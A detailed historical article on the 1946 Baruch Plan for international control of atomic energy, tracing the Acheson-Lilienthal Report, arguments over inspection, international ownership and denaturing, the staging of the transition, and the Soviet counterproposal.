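# The Baruch Plan: the failed 1946 offer to put atomic energy under international control

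## The atomic monopoly and the origin of the offer

The Baruch Plan was a 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It came from the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the UN had created that January to negotiate on the subject. Baruch took most of the plan from a State Department report of March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under the plan, a new international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all work that could lead to a bomb, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead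 proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The negotiations had failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about artificial intelligence. They call it a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. How much the United States was offering depends on what it had in 1946 and how long it could expect to keep its monopoly.

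### What the United States had

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and a bomb needs a material in which this chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. In 1946 the two usable materials were uranium-235 and plutonium. Both are called fissile materials, and producing enough of either was the hardest part of making a bomb.

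Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically the same, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate them using the very small difference in their weight. One plant pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let slightly more of the lighter kind through. Another sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curved more tightly.

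The other route was to make plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb programme, explained to the Secretary of War in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945) that plutonium was a new element. The Hanford reactors made it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons; an atom that absorbs one turns into plutonium within days. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists could separate them, but the reactor material was so radioactive that operators had to do this by remote control.

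The United States used both kinds of atomic bomb in August 1945. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive, and the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki with the force of about 21,000 tons, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

The bomb was hard to control because a country building an atomic power industry would need much the same plants as one making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the section reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes peaceful and military development as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. A country could promise not to make bombs, build the whole industry openly, and then have only the last steps left to make one.

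The American monopoly included a small stock of bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which no other country could match, and the knowledge of how to build and run them. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock at fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947. Oppenheimer and the other consultants listed the knowledge, from pure theory to the practical details of the work, as a separate element of the monopoly. They also accepted that sharing any part of it could speed up a rival's effort.

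The American monopoly also depended on uranium ore. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore typically yielded 65 per cent uranium. The wartime authorities kept the mine so secret that it disappeared from maps, and after the war the United States held on to its control of the mine to keep the Soviet Union out. Experts in 1946 knew of only a few deposits of such quality, including one at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and it seemed realistic to control the bomb by controlling the mines. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than expected, so this part of the monopoly was weaker than it had seemed.

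American officials disagreed widely about how long the atomic monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who ran the government's war research, thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, while Groves thought it would take twenty. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* records both estimates. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The gap between the estimates accounts for much of the quarrel over policy, because a government expecting a twenty-year monopoly could keep the weapon as leverage, but one expecting only four years had reason to trade the monopoly away before it ended.

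The consultants leaned towards the short estimate. They conceded that the claim was controversial, but argued that competent scientists all over the world knew the basic science and that every country wanted the kind of industry it required anyway. They also argued that the offer was in the United States' own interest, because a country historically reluctant to strike first might be worse placed than most in a world where many countries had atomic bombs. On this view, the United States would be giving up an advantage that it was going to lose.

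### From Bohr's memorandum to the Moscow agreement

The idea of an offer was older than the bomb. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned of the Anglo-American project in England, and in 1944 took his worries to Churchill and then to Roosevelt. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces long passages from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944. Bohr argued, roughly, that an arms race would leave a permanent danger after any advantage from the bomb had passed. Preventing a secret race would require openness about industry, including military preparations, and no country would accept that much openness without a guarantee of common security. He concluded that the allies should raise the matter early, while they were still fighting on the same side.

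Bohr pressed the point about timing harder in a second memorandum in March 1945, warning that if the United States waited until its preparations were far advanced, the approach might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". The warning was shrewd, given how Moscow received Baruch's offer fifteen months later. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Bohr gave no specifics about stages, checking compliance, or what would happen to existing plants and bombs.

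In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected in writing the idea of seeking international control by telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) shows. Roosevelt kept the agreement from his advisers, but Bush came to suspect that the President had in mind an Anglo-American monopoly after the war, and feared that it would drive the Soviet Union into an all-out effort.

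On 30 September, Bush and Conant sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, the question fell to Harry Truman, who had only just heard of the project. His advisers disagreed. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, but Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

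At Potsdam, Stimson had doubted that any control system could work if it included a police state. By September he had concluded that the bomb could not be used to force change in the Soviet state, and that waiting would do more harm than approaching the Soviets. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) set out a bargain on 11 September. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union also refrained. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

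Stimson admitted that Moscow might cheat and get its bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would feed Soviet distrust and spoil the chance of any lasting agreement. Whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less to him than their relations with other countries once they had it. He insisted, "beyond all other considerations", that the United States approach Moscow itself, directly and with British backing. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme that came out of a conference full of small nations. Robert Patterson, who would soon succeed Stimson, agreed with him thoroughly in a memo to Truman, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War* (Patterson).

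On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a declaration calling for a commission under the United Nations (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders acknowledged that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the weapon. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They would share practical industrial knowledge only once there were "effective enforceable safeguards", because it was largely the same knowledge needed to make a bomb. They also wanted the commission to work in stages, each of which would build confidence for the next. American officials drew up more detailed staged plans before the end of the year.

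Byrnes took the proposal to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on the agenda, and they surprised him by agreeing to nearly all of the proposal. On 22 December Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked for one change, which was to make the new commission subordinate to the Security Council, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Byrnes agreed the next day that it should report to the Council, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945).

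### The Commission and the veto

The UN General Assembly created the Commission on 24 January 1946, in the first resolution it ever adopted, by 47 votes to none with four members not voting. In the text, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the Assembly asked for specific proposals on four matters:

- the exchange of basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
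- control of atomic energy, as far as necessary to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes;
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect countries that complied from those that did not.

The wording and the instruction to proceed by stages both came almost unchanged from the November declaration. The Assembly did not say which of the four tasks should come first, so each side could later claim that the mandate supported the order it preferred.

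Every country on the Security Council had a seat on the Commission, and so did Canada, in recognition of its wartime part in atomic development. The twelve members in 1946 were the Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), its six other members, and Canada. The Commission could only make recommendations. Its rules called for a simple majority, with no veto, according to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

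Substantive decisions of the Security Council needed seven of its eleven votes, and any of the five permanent members could veto them. Procedural decisions were exempt from the veto. The Assembly had made the Commission answerable to the Council in everything that affected security, so Molotov's amendment had real consequences. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so the Soviets could expect to lose majority votes there, but in the Council they could veto any substantive decision.

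The same rule also affected punishment. If the Security Council had to act against a violation of an atomic treaty, any permanent member that broke the treaty, including the United States, could veto action against itself.

### Baruch and the spring of 1946

The US government needed a position to take to the planned commission. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant, Groves and the former War Department official John McCloy as members. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and development agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was its scientific expert and most influential member. The other three, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, came from industry.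 The consultants decided that inspection alone could not provide security and that an international authority would have to take over the dangerous work. Acheson's committee sent the consultants' report to Byrnes on 17 March.

On the same day, Truman asked Baruch to lead for the United States at the UN. Baruch was seventy-five and had served presidents since the First World War. Summerscales writes that Truman trusted him to defend American interests and would not accept any agreement that removed American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. But Baruch wanted a plan of his own and disliked being tied to a report that was already public. After several months of argument, he accepted most of it but insisted on adding definite penalties, which Acheson and Lilienthal's group had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow.

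By then there was plenty of distrust. In February 1946 Canada had revealed a Soviet spy ring whose targets included atomic secrets. In early March the Soviet Union kept its wartime troops in Iran past the date it had promised to withdraw them. A few days later Churchill, now out of office, said at Fulton, Missouri, with Truman on the platform, that an "iron curtain" had come down across Europe. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and its officials saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it once had of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The Department of Energy's historians see something closer to caution, with the government unwilling to give up its deterrent until adequate controls existed.

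Under the plan Baruch presented on 14 June, the Authority would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Any country that broke the rules would face set penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

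## International ownership of dangerous atomic work

When Lilienthal's group of consultants first met in January 1946, they started, as most people did, with the idea of a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and inspectors to check that countries kept to it. After several weeks of trying to make this work, all five concluded that it could not, as Barnard and colleagues explain in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The reasons it failed led them to argue for international ownership of atomic plants, which they had not planned at the start.

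### Why inspectors could not enforce a ban

If only the bomb were banned, nearly all of an atomic industry would stay legal, so an inspector visiting a plutonium plant would see nothing illegal. The inspector would have to find out what the owners intended to do with the plutonium, and keep checking for as long as the plant ran.

The consultants worked out what inspection would involve, with help from a committee of Manhattan Project experts. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the weapon, and every alternative route between stages, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would need to know each plant as well as its operators did. They would also need to do their own research, because they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

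Inspection would also take many people. By one estimate, a single porous-barrier separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would check the staff, regardless of rank, as well as the instruments and accounts, and would keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also expected some inspectors to face threats or bribes, and governments to accuse each other of both.

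The consultants also doubted that good people would take such work. They compared the inspectors to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and thought the inspectors' motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". But Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects civilian nuclear plants, employs the kind of professional inspector that the consultants thought nobody would want to be.

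The argument from rivalry has lasted better, and the consultants put the most weight on it. If two countries build atomic industries and both promise to make no bombs, each knows that the other could convert its plants and attack without warning. Each therefore has a reason to prepare in secret, even if it would prefer to keep the treaty, and its preparations would give the other a stronger reason to do the same. The treaty would leave this fear in place, and more inspectors or better instruments would not remove it.

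According to Wu, Conant and Groves, two members of Acheson's committee, thought the consultants' draft went too far in playing down the need for inspection, and Conant considered it vital that inspectors could go where they needed to. Lilienthal readily made changes, though the tone on inspection stayed negative. In the final text, the consultants called inspection a vital part of any system and objected only to relying on it alone. They wanted to reduce the inspectors' job to something manageable.

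### How a monopoly would make cheating visible

To simplify inspection, the consultants changed what would be illegal. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so a country that opened its own mine would break the treaty, whatever it planned to do with the ore. An inspector would only have to establish that the mine existed, not judge the country's intentions. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Likewise, a government that built its own reactor would break the treaty whether it wanted only electricity or plutonium for bombs.

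The consultants' rule would also have given earlier warning. If only weapons were banned, the first clear violation might come when a country took plutonium out of its reactor and began to shape it, leaving little time to respond. Under the consultants' rule, the first clear violation would come at the mine, before the country had any fissile material.

The consultants knew of responsible people who wanted to suppress the whole subject, but they opposed a treaty banning mines and reactors everywhere. They thought a ban would be hopeless, because no police force could stop scientific curiosity, and wasteful, because atomic energy promised electric power and new tools for medicine and research. If national governments could not run the plants, an international body would have to. The consultants thought this would help expose cheating, because engineers who designed reactors would recognise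 a disguised one and hear of new methods before a cheat could exploit them. The Authority could also recruit people who wanted to build something, and let them inspect in the course of their other work.

The plan depended on having a manageable number of things to forbid. The number was limited because uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. A system that controlled uranium would therefore control every process that depended on it, with rules on thorium to guard against leaks.

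The consultants claimed only that this would hold for the next decade or two. They also ruled out, for the foreseeable future, releasing energy on earth by fusing light atoms, as the sun does. The United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but the explosion needed an atomic bomb as a trigger, so a country that wanted the new weapon still had to get uranium or plutonium first.

Warning signs would help only if someone saw them, and the consultants admitted that a country might hide a mine or a plant by camouflage or in a remote place. They answered that a secret programme large enough to be worth the risk would need a series of big and unusual undertakings, from the mine to the bomb, and that no country could hide them all. This argument is good for a country that starts from nothing, but weaker for one that gets its fissile material ready-made. Wu remarks that the consultants seem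 to have given little thought to a black market in such material.

### Dangerous work and safe work

The Authority's monopoly would cover only what the consultants called dangerous activities. In their account, a country that wants a bomb has three problems: finding the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making that into a weapon. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these, or if its operators could make it do so by minor alterations. A uranium mine was dangerous by this test, though a mine alone is a long way from a bomb. The list came to four items:

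- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enrichment, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Everything else could stay with governments, universities and companies, under licence where it involved fissile material. The clearest case was radioactive tracers, small amounts of material that doctors and scientists can follow through a body or a chemical process. The consultants also included small research reactors, which would hold and produce too little fissile material to matter for weapons. The consultants were more hesitant about large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but included them provided that the reactors ran on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs and that somebody supervised their design and operation.

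The consultants wanted the work left to nations to be safe for physical reasons. Even if the people running a licensed laboratory wanted to build a bomb, their reactor should be unable to help them. If the line between national and international work was sound, the Authority's staff could largely leave most of the world's atomic scientists alone. Limiting the Authority's role also made the plan easier to accept. The consultants worried that if the Authority took over more than it had to, the concentration of power might "make the price of security seem too high".

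However, the safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. The licensed power reactors needed fuel from the Authority's own production reactors, and the consultants calculated that for every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor, about one more had to come from a dangerous one. If atomic power grew into a large industry, roughly half of it would be an international monopoly.

According to the summary of the Report reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants expected that the line between safe and dangerous activities might shift in either direction, and they gave the Authority the continuing task of re-examining it. This was one reason the Authority had to do research, including research on bombs. If a discovery made a safe activity dangerous, some country would have to hand over plants it had built lawfully. The consultants raised this difficulty and left it for later negotiators to solve.

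### From the mine to the licensed reactor

The Authority would own or lease every deposit that contained useful quantities of uranium. Its geologists would survey the world for new deposits and resurvey areas as knowledge improved, so countries would have to let them in. The Authority would do all the mining itself and sell any by-products, such as vanadium or radium, through ordinary commercial channels. It might leave some deposits unmined because their output would be too hard to audit.

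The ore would go to a refinery that the Authority owned and operated, and the refined metal or salt would go into a stockpile that it also owned. The uranium would then go to a production plant, either a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge or a reactor like those at Hanford. The Authority would own and run these plants too, and would eventually take over the existing American ones. Because it would design new plants as well as guard them, it could choose a layout or process that made theft easier to detect.

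The production reactors would also give off a lot of heat, which engineers hoped to turn into electricity. In the chapter on organisation reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants suggested that the Authority hand over this power at the edge of the plant, as steam or current. The host country would then decide how to distribute and use it.

The uranium-235 and plutonium would remain the Authority's property after they left its plants. A university or power company that wanted a reactor would submit its design and, once the Authority approved it, receive a licence to build and a lease on the fuel. The consultants assumed that the Authority would deal with governments and leave each government to deal with its own companies. The lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to visit, and the consultants hoped that the operators would welcome them for their technical advice.

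Power reactors would need closer attention than small research reactors, because an operator who slipped ordinary uranium or thorium into one could produce new fissile material. The consultants therefore wanted designs that left no space for these materials and had structural parts of iron or lead that nobody could remove. They thought the Authority would have no fuel to spare for such reactors for several years, which left time to work out the details.

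A country could own a reactor, a power station and a laboratory full of isotopes, but never the uranium or plutonium. Several questions about money remained open, including what the Authority would pay for the deposits it took over and which mines it would work when it did not need them all.

### The strategic balance and the seizure of a plant

Even if the Authority owned every dangerous plant in the world, each would stand in some country, whose government could send soldiers to seize it. The consultants did not expect the Authority to stop them. They wrote that a United Nations guard at the plants might be desirable, but that "it could be little more than a token".

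The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan for spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would face others with similar plants on theirs. They called this a strategic balance. By contrast, they admitted that under the American monopoly of 1946, other countries could only trust American intentions or secretly build their own bomb. Baruch also proposed spreading dangerous activities and stockpiles around the world.

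Even with the plan in full operation, a government could seize the Authority's plutonium reactor and the extraction plant beside it. In his speech to the Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that such a seizure might allow a country to make a bomb in 12 months. The consultants thought that "a year or more" would pass before it had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The two estimates are compatible because Baruch was counting the months to the first bomb, and he presumed that nobody would start a war with only one.

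If a country seized the Authority's plants on its territory, the other governments would know at once, because a seizure would be obvious. They would have about a year to threaten or attack that country, or to take over the plants on their own territory and start making bombs themselves. If the plants were evenly matched and every country began at the same time, the one that broke the agreement would gain no lead.

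So the strategic balance could not prevent an arms race. It could only mean that the main competitors would start from equal positions if the system collapsed. The consultants had asked for something similar at the outset, when one of their tests for any plan was that its failure should leave a country such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other.

A government that planned a seizure could first secretly train bomb designers and set up workshops, so the others would start their year behind it. Baruch warned that with secret preparation a bomb might come "perhaps even in a much shorter time". A country that found a store of pure plutonium next to the reactor would also not have to wait for the reactor to make any. The consultants therefore wanted stocks kept as small as the engineering allowed and, as far as practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

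Countries with no plants would get the same warning as everyone else but would have nothing to take over in response, and the consultants' assurance that nobody need feel insecure covered only "the major powers". The policy also had an economic drawback, because the Authority would have to place its production plants according to their effect on the balance between countries, even if other countries needed the power more. Moscow came to fear that a hostile majority would decide where the plants went.

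The consultants concluded from the year of warning that sensible siting could make a seizure pointless. Baruch thought the same year left no time for debate, and used it to argue for penalties that no country could veto.

### Denaturing

The activities classed as safe, and to some extent the strategic balance, relied on denaturing. This meant mixing the fissile material with a different isotope of the same element, one whose atoms have a slightly different weight. A suitable mixture would still work in a reactor but would make a poor bomb or none at all, and no ordinary chemical process could separate the two isotopes. For uranium, the obvious choice was uranium-238, which the Oak Ridge plants had been built to remove.

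Barnard and colleagues did not present denaturing as a complete safeguard. They wrote that a country could reverse it in plants smaller than Oak Ridge, though only with great effort and skill. Inventing a bomb that worked with denatured material would take major research, but it did not seem to them impossible in principle. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. It would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of its intensely radioactive waste, remove the added isotope and build a weapons plant.

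These cautions were overlooked when the State Department published the Report on 28 March 1946. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the document and wrote that the whole plan depended on it. The technical facts were secret, so readers could not judge for themselves. Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April.

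Twelve scientists signed it, including Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Arthur Compton. They were mostly correcting the newspapers, and pointed out that nobody had proposed relying on denaturing alone. They thought denaturing would probably "play a helpful part" within the wider plan. Later accounts sometimes treat their statement as an attack on the Report, but two of the signatories, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the Report.

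In the full text reproduced by Atomic Archive, the scientists estimated that a country would need one to three years to build the separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. They concluded that it would be unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that in some cases denaturing would only weaken a bomb, though by a large factor.

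Denaturing could therefore provide a delay only if the rest of the system had already ensured that there were no hidden separation plants. *Time* had this dependence backwards. If denaturing had failed completely, the Authority would still have had its monopoly of mines and production plants, and a national mine would still have been a warning sign. Governments and companies would have lost the large power reactors and kept little more than tracers and small research reactors. That would have been a serious loss, since cheap power was much of what the plan offered countries that would never have built a bomb.

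Baruch was more sceptical than the consultants and told the Commission that the public seemed to have "overestimated" denaturing as a safety measure. The Commission's reports allowed national use of denatured material only if the process proved feasible. Twenty-five years later, Wu found the principle still "undemonstrated in practice" and took this as a warning to diplomats who rely on scientists' forecasts.

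That verdict is too harsh for uranium. Most power reactors now run on fuel with only a few per cent of uranium-235, which is far too dilute for a bomb without further enrichment. But plutonium-240, the isotope that was supposed to spoil plutonium for weapons, only makes a bomb harder to design and its force harder to predict. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. An Authority that had leased out plutonium fuel as safe in the 1950s would have had to recall it.

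### What Baruch changed

Baruch changed the plan less on ownership than on punishment. In his speech of 14 June, he proposed most of the same functions for the Authority as the Report had.

| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium deposits | The Authority "must own them or control them under effective leasing arrangements" | The Authority should "bring them under its dominion" |
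| Production plants | "owned and conducted by the Authority" | "complete managerial control" of production; the Authority "must own and control the product" |
| Research on explosives | Among the activities "dangerous for national exploitation" | The Authority's "sole and exclusive right" |
| National and private work | The Authority should take on no "more activities than are essential for purposes of security" | "as little interference as may be" with existing economic arrangements |

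Baruch's proposal on research hardly differed from the consultants'. He gave the Authority exclusive rights over work on explosives and justified this in nearly the same words they had used, arguing that only the best-informed body in the field could tell dangerous work from safe.

The two texts are also closer on private industry than later accounts suggest. Both required licences, and Baruch would have opened to countries and their citizens the same fields that the consultants had listed, including "to some extent the production of power". Wu nonetheless contrasts the consultants' enthusiasm for national and private work with Baruch's concern to have it licensed and inspected. Wu also cites Baruch's remark that he was neither endorsing nor disapproving of "national authorities", but that remark concerned how far government atomic energy agencies should be subordinate to the Authority, not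 private reactors.

The main change concerned the mines. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, did not believe that an international body could manage all the world's sources of uranium. Mining executives told Baruch the same thing, and one of them warned that international management would upset wages and cause endless trouble among staff of different nationalities. John Hancock, another of Baruch's advisers, objected that international ownership would violate the rights of private enterprise. He also argued that no country would give up a mine that mattered to its economy just because uranium was a by-product.

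Hancock wanted more inspection and less ownership. Acheson told him the Russians would never accept inspection as the main safeguard, and they left the question unsettled. Baruch chose the word "dominion", which could cover anything from outright ownership to the licensing of private mines. He said in his speech that the exact form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit.

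A later memorandum from the American delegation, quoted by Wu, gave the Authority "complete and absolute ownership of all uranium and thorium produced", but left national mines in operation under its control. The Authority would thus own the ore once it left the ground. From the refinery onwards, uranium would be handled much as the Report proposed. The consultants had been willing to lease deposits instead of buying them all, but their plan allowed only the Authority to mine, and Baruch gave up that rule.

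The UN Atomic Energy Commission took the same view in December 1946, finding that international ownership of mines and of ore in the ground was "not to be regarded as mandatory". Its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) includes a chapter on how to prevent the diversion of uranium from "declared mines and mills". A country could lawfully work a declared mine, so the mine's existence would no longer be a warning. Inspectors would have to check that all of its ore reached the Authority. The consultants had designed their monopoly so that inspectors would not have to judge whether a permitted operation was following the rules.

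## The order of steps and the American bombs in the transition

The Authority would have needed years to take over the world's uranium and atomic plants, and the United States meant to keep its bombs for most of that time. American officials wanted the transition to happen in steps, which negotiators called stages, to limit the damage if Moscow cheated. To Soviet officials, the stages meant opening their country to foreigners while only the United States had atomic weapons. The two governments never agreed on the order of the stages.

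### Why the Americans insisted on stages

Lilienthal's consultants had not planned to write about stages, and in their first draft they said only that the Authority would have to begin with a survey of raw materials. According to Wu, Acheson's committee pressed them for more. Bush pointed out that American soldiers were going home and the country now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Putting the whole plan into effect at once would leave the Soviet Union militarily stronger. Acheson saw the transition as a test in which bad faith during the first phase would rule out a second. Groves wanted the consultants to be as explicit as possible, so that Americans could see where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

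The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, and feared that a ready-made American schedule would put other governments off. They gave in and wrote the section because somebody else would have written it if they had refused.

In the chapter they added, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants separated the steps the plan required from those that governments could negotiate. Control of raw materials was a required step and "the first job that the Authority must undertake". The timing of almost everything the United States had to surrender, including the bombs and the laboratory at Los Alamos, was open to negotiation. The consultants thought this timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

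The Report also reassured American readers that the main plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". In *The Nation* in April 1946, the journalist I. F. Stone singled out this sentence as the very thought that would alarm foreigners. D. F. Fleming's chapter *January 1946–July 1949* quotes Stone's complaint that the Report asked for "an immediate quid for a distant quo".

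Acheson's committee also left open the date for ending bomb production. In a covering letter, it explained that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work. Production would have to stop at some stage, but the American government would decide when, under its constitutional processes, so foreign governments could not tell from the Report how long they would have to wait.

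### What each side would give up, and when

Bush had drawn up the first plan with definite stages in November 1945. A committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, revised it for the Moscow conference in December. The table compares these two plans, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarise them, with the three proposals of 1946.

| Plan | What the United States would give up, and when | What the Soviet Union would give up, and when |
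|---|---|---|
| Bush plan, November 1945 | Basic science first; practical know-how gradually, alongside inspection; bombs last, by converting them to peaceful uses | Access to basic research first; then inspection and information on raw materials and plants; military use of what it learned |
| Cohen-Pasvolsky plan, December 1945 | The same, but a later stage could start before an earlier one had finished | The same, also without a strict sequence |
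| Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Some theory during the negotiations; more information as the Authority took up each task; plants, stocks and bombs on dates that governments would negotiate | Access for surveyors and control of its uranium first; any dangerous plants of its own on dates that governments would negotiate |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Enough information to explain the proposals during the talks; more after ratification; bomb-making and bombs only once control and penalties were in force | Information about its uranium, and control over it, among the earliest steps; other dangerous activities stage by stage; its veto over punishment |
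| Soviet draft convention, June 1946 | The right to make or use bombs as soon as the treaty took effect; all existing bombs within three months | The right to make or use bombs as soon as the treaty took effect; inspection only if a later agreement required it |

All four American plans dealt with the bombs at or near the end, or at a date that nobody had fixed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the result a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could abandon the process and lose almost nothing. They present the early survey of Soviet uranium as a feature of Baruch's plan, but he inherited it from the Report. His wording, which made uranium "one of its earliest purposes", was slightly looser than the Report's. He added the condition that bomb production would end only once there was a system of punishment as well as a system of control.

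Baruch said little else about stages in June, and according to Wu the American memoranda that followed did not say when the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Commission's majority later agreed that countries should eliminate atomic weapons when the safeguards in operation gave security to everyone taking part. The Commission would decide when each stage was complete. The agreed wording contained no date, and the Soviets kept asking what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy the bombs.

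### The Soviet draft convention

Moscow had accepted the principle of stages in December 1945, mainly, as Wu reports, in return for the Commission's link to the Security Council. But the Soviet proposal of 19 June 1946 put the stages in a different order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, needed only three pages. Each country that joined would promise:

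- never to use atomic weapons, in any circumstances;
- not to make or keep them;
- to destroy all its stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty's taking effect.

The draft defined a violation as a serious crime against humanity. Within six months, each country would pass laws to punish violators severely. The treaty would have no end date and would be open to every country, whether or not it belonged to the UN. It would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council. It would then bind every country in the world.

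On the same day, the Soviet delegate, Gromyko, submitted a companion paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). It called for one committee to organise the exchange of scientific information and another to work out ways to prevent the production of atomic weapons, including measures of control and "a system of sanctions". Fleming argues that if these words meant anything, they implied some kind of international control organisation. But the Department of Energy points out that Gromyko wanted governments to consider such measures only after the ban was in force. The Security Council, with its veto, would have overseen both committees.

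According to a press report from late July, *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko defended this order by asking why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy was for peaceful use. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, answered with a list of earlier bans that had failed, beginning with the ban on poisoning wells. When other delegates pressed Gromyko on how his treaty would work, he replied that no control system would work without international trust. Van Kleffens could have made the same objection to the American plan, but under that plan inspectors would at least have been at work before anyone had to disarm.

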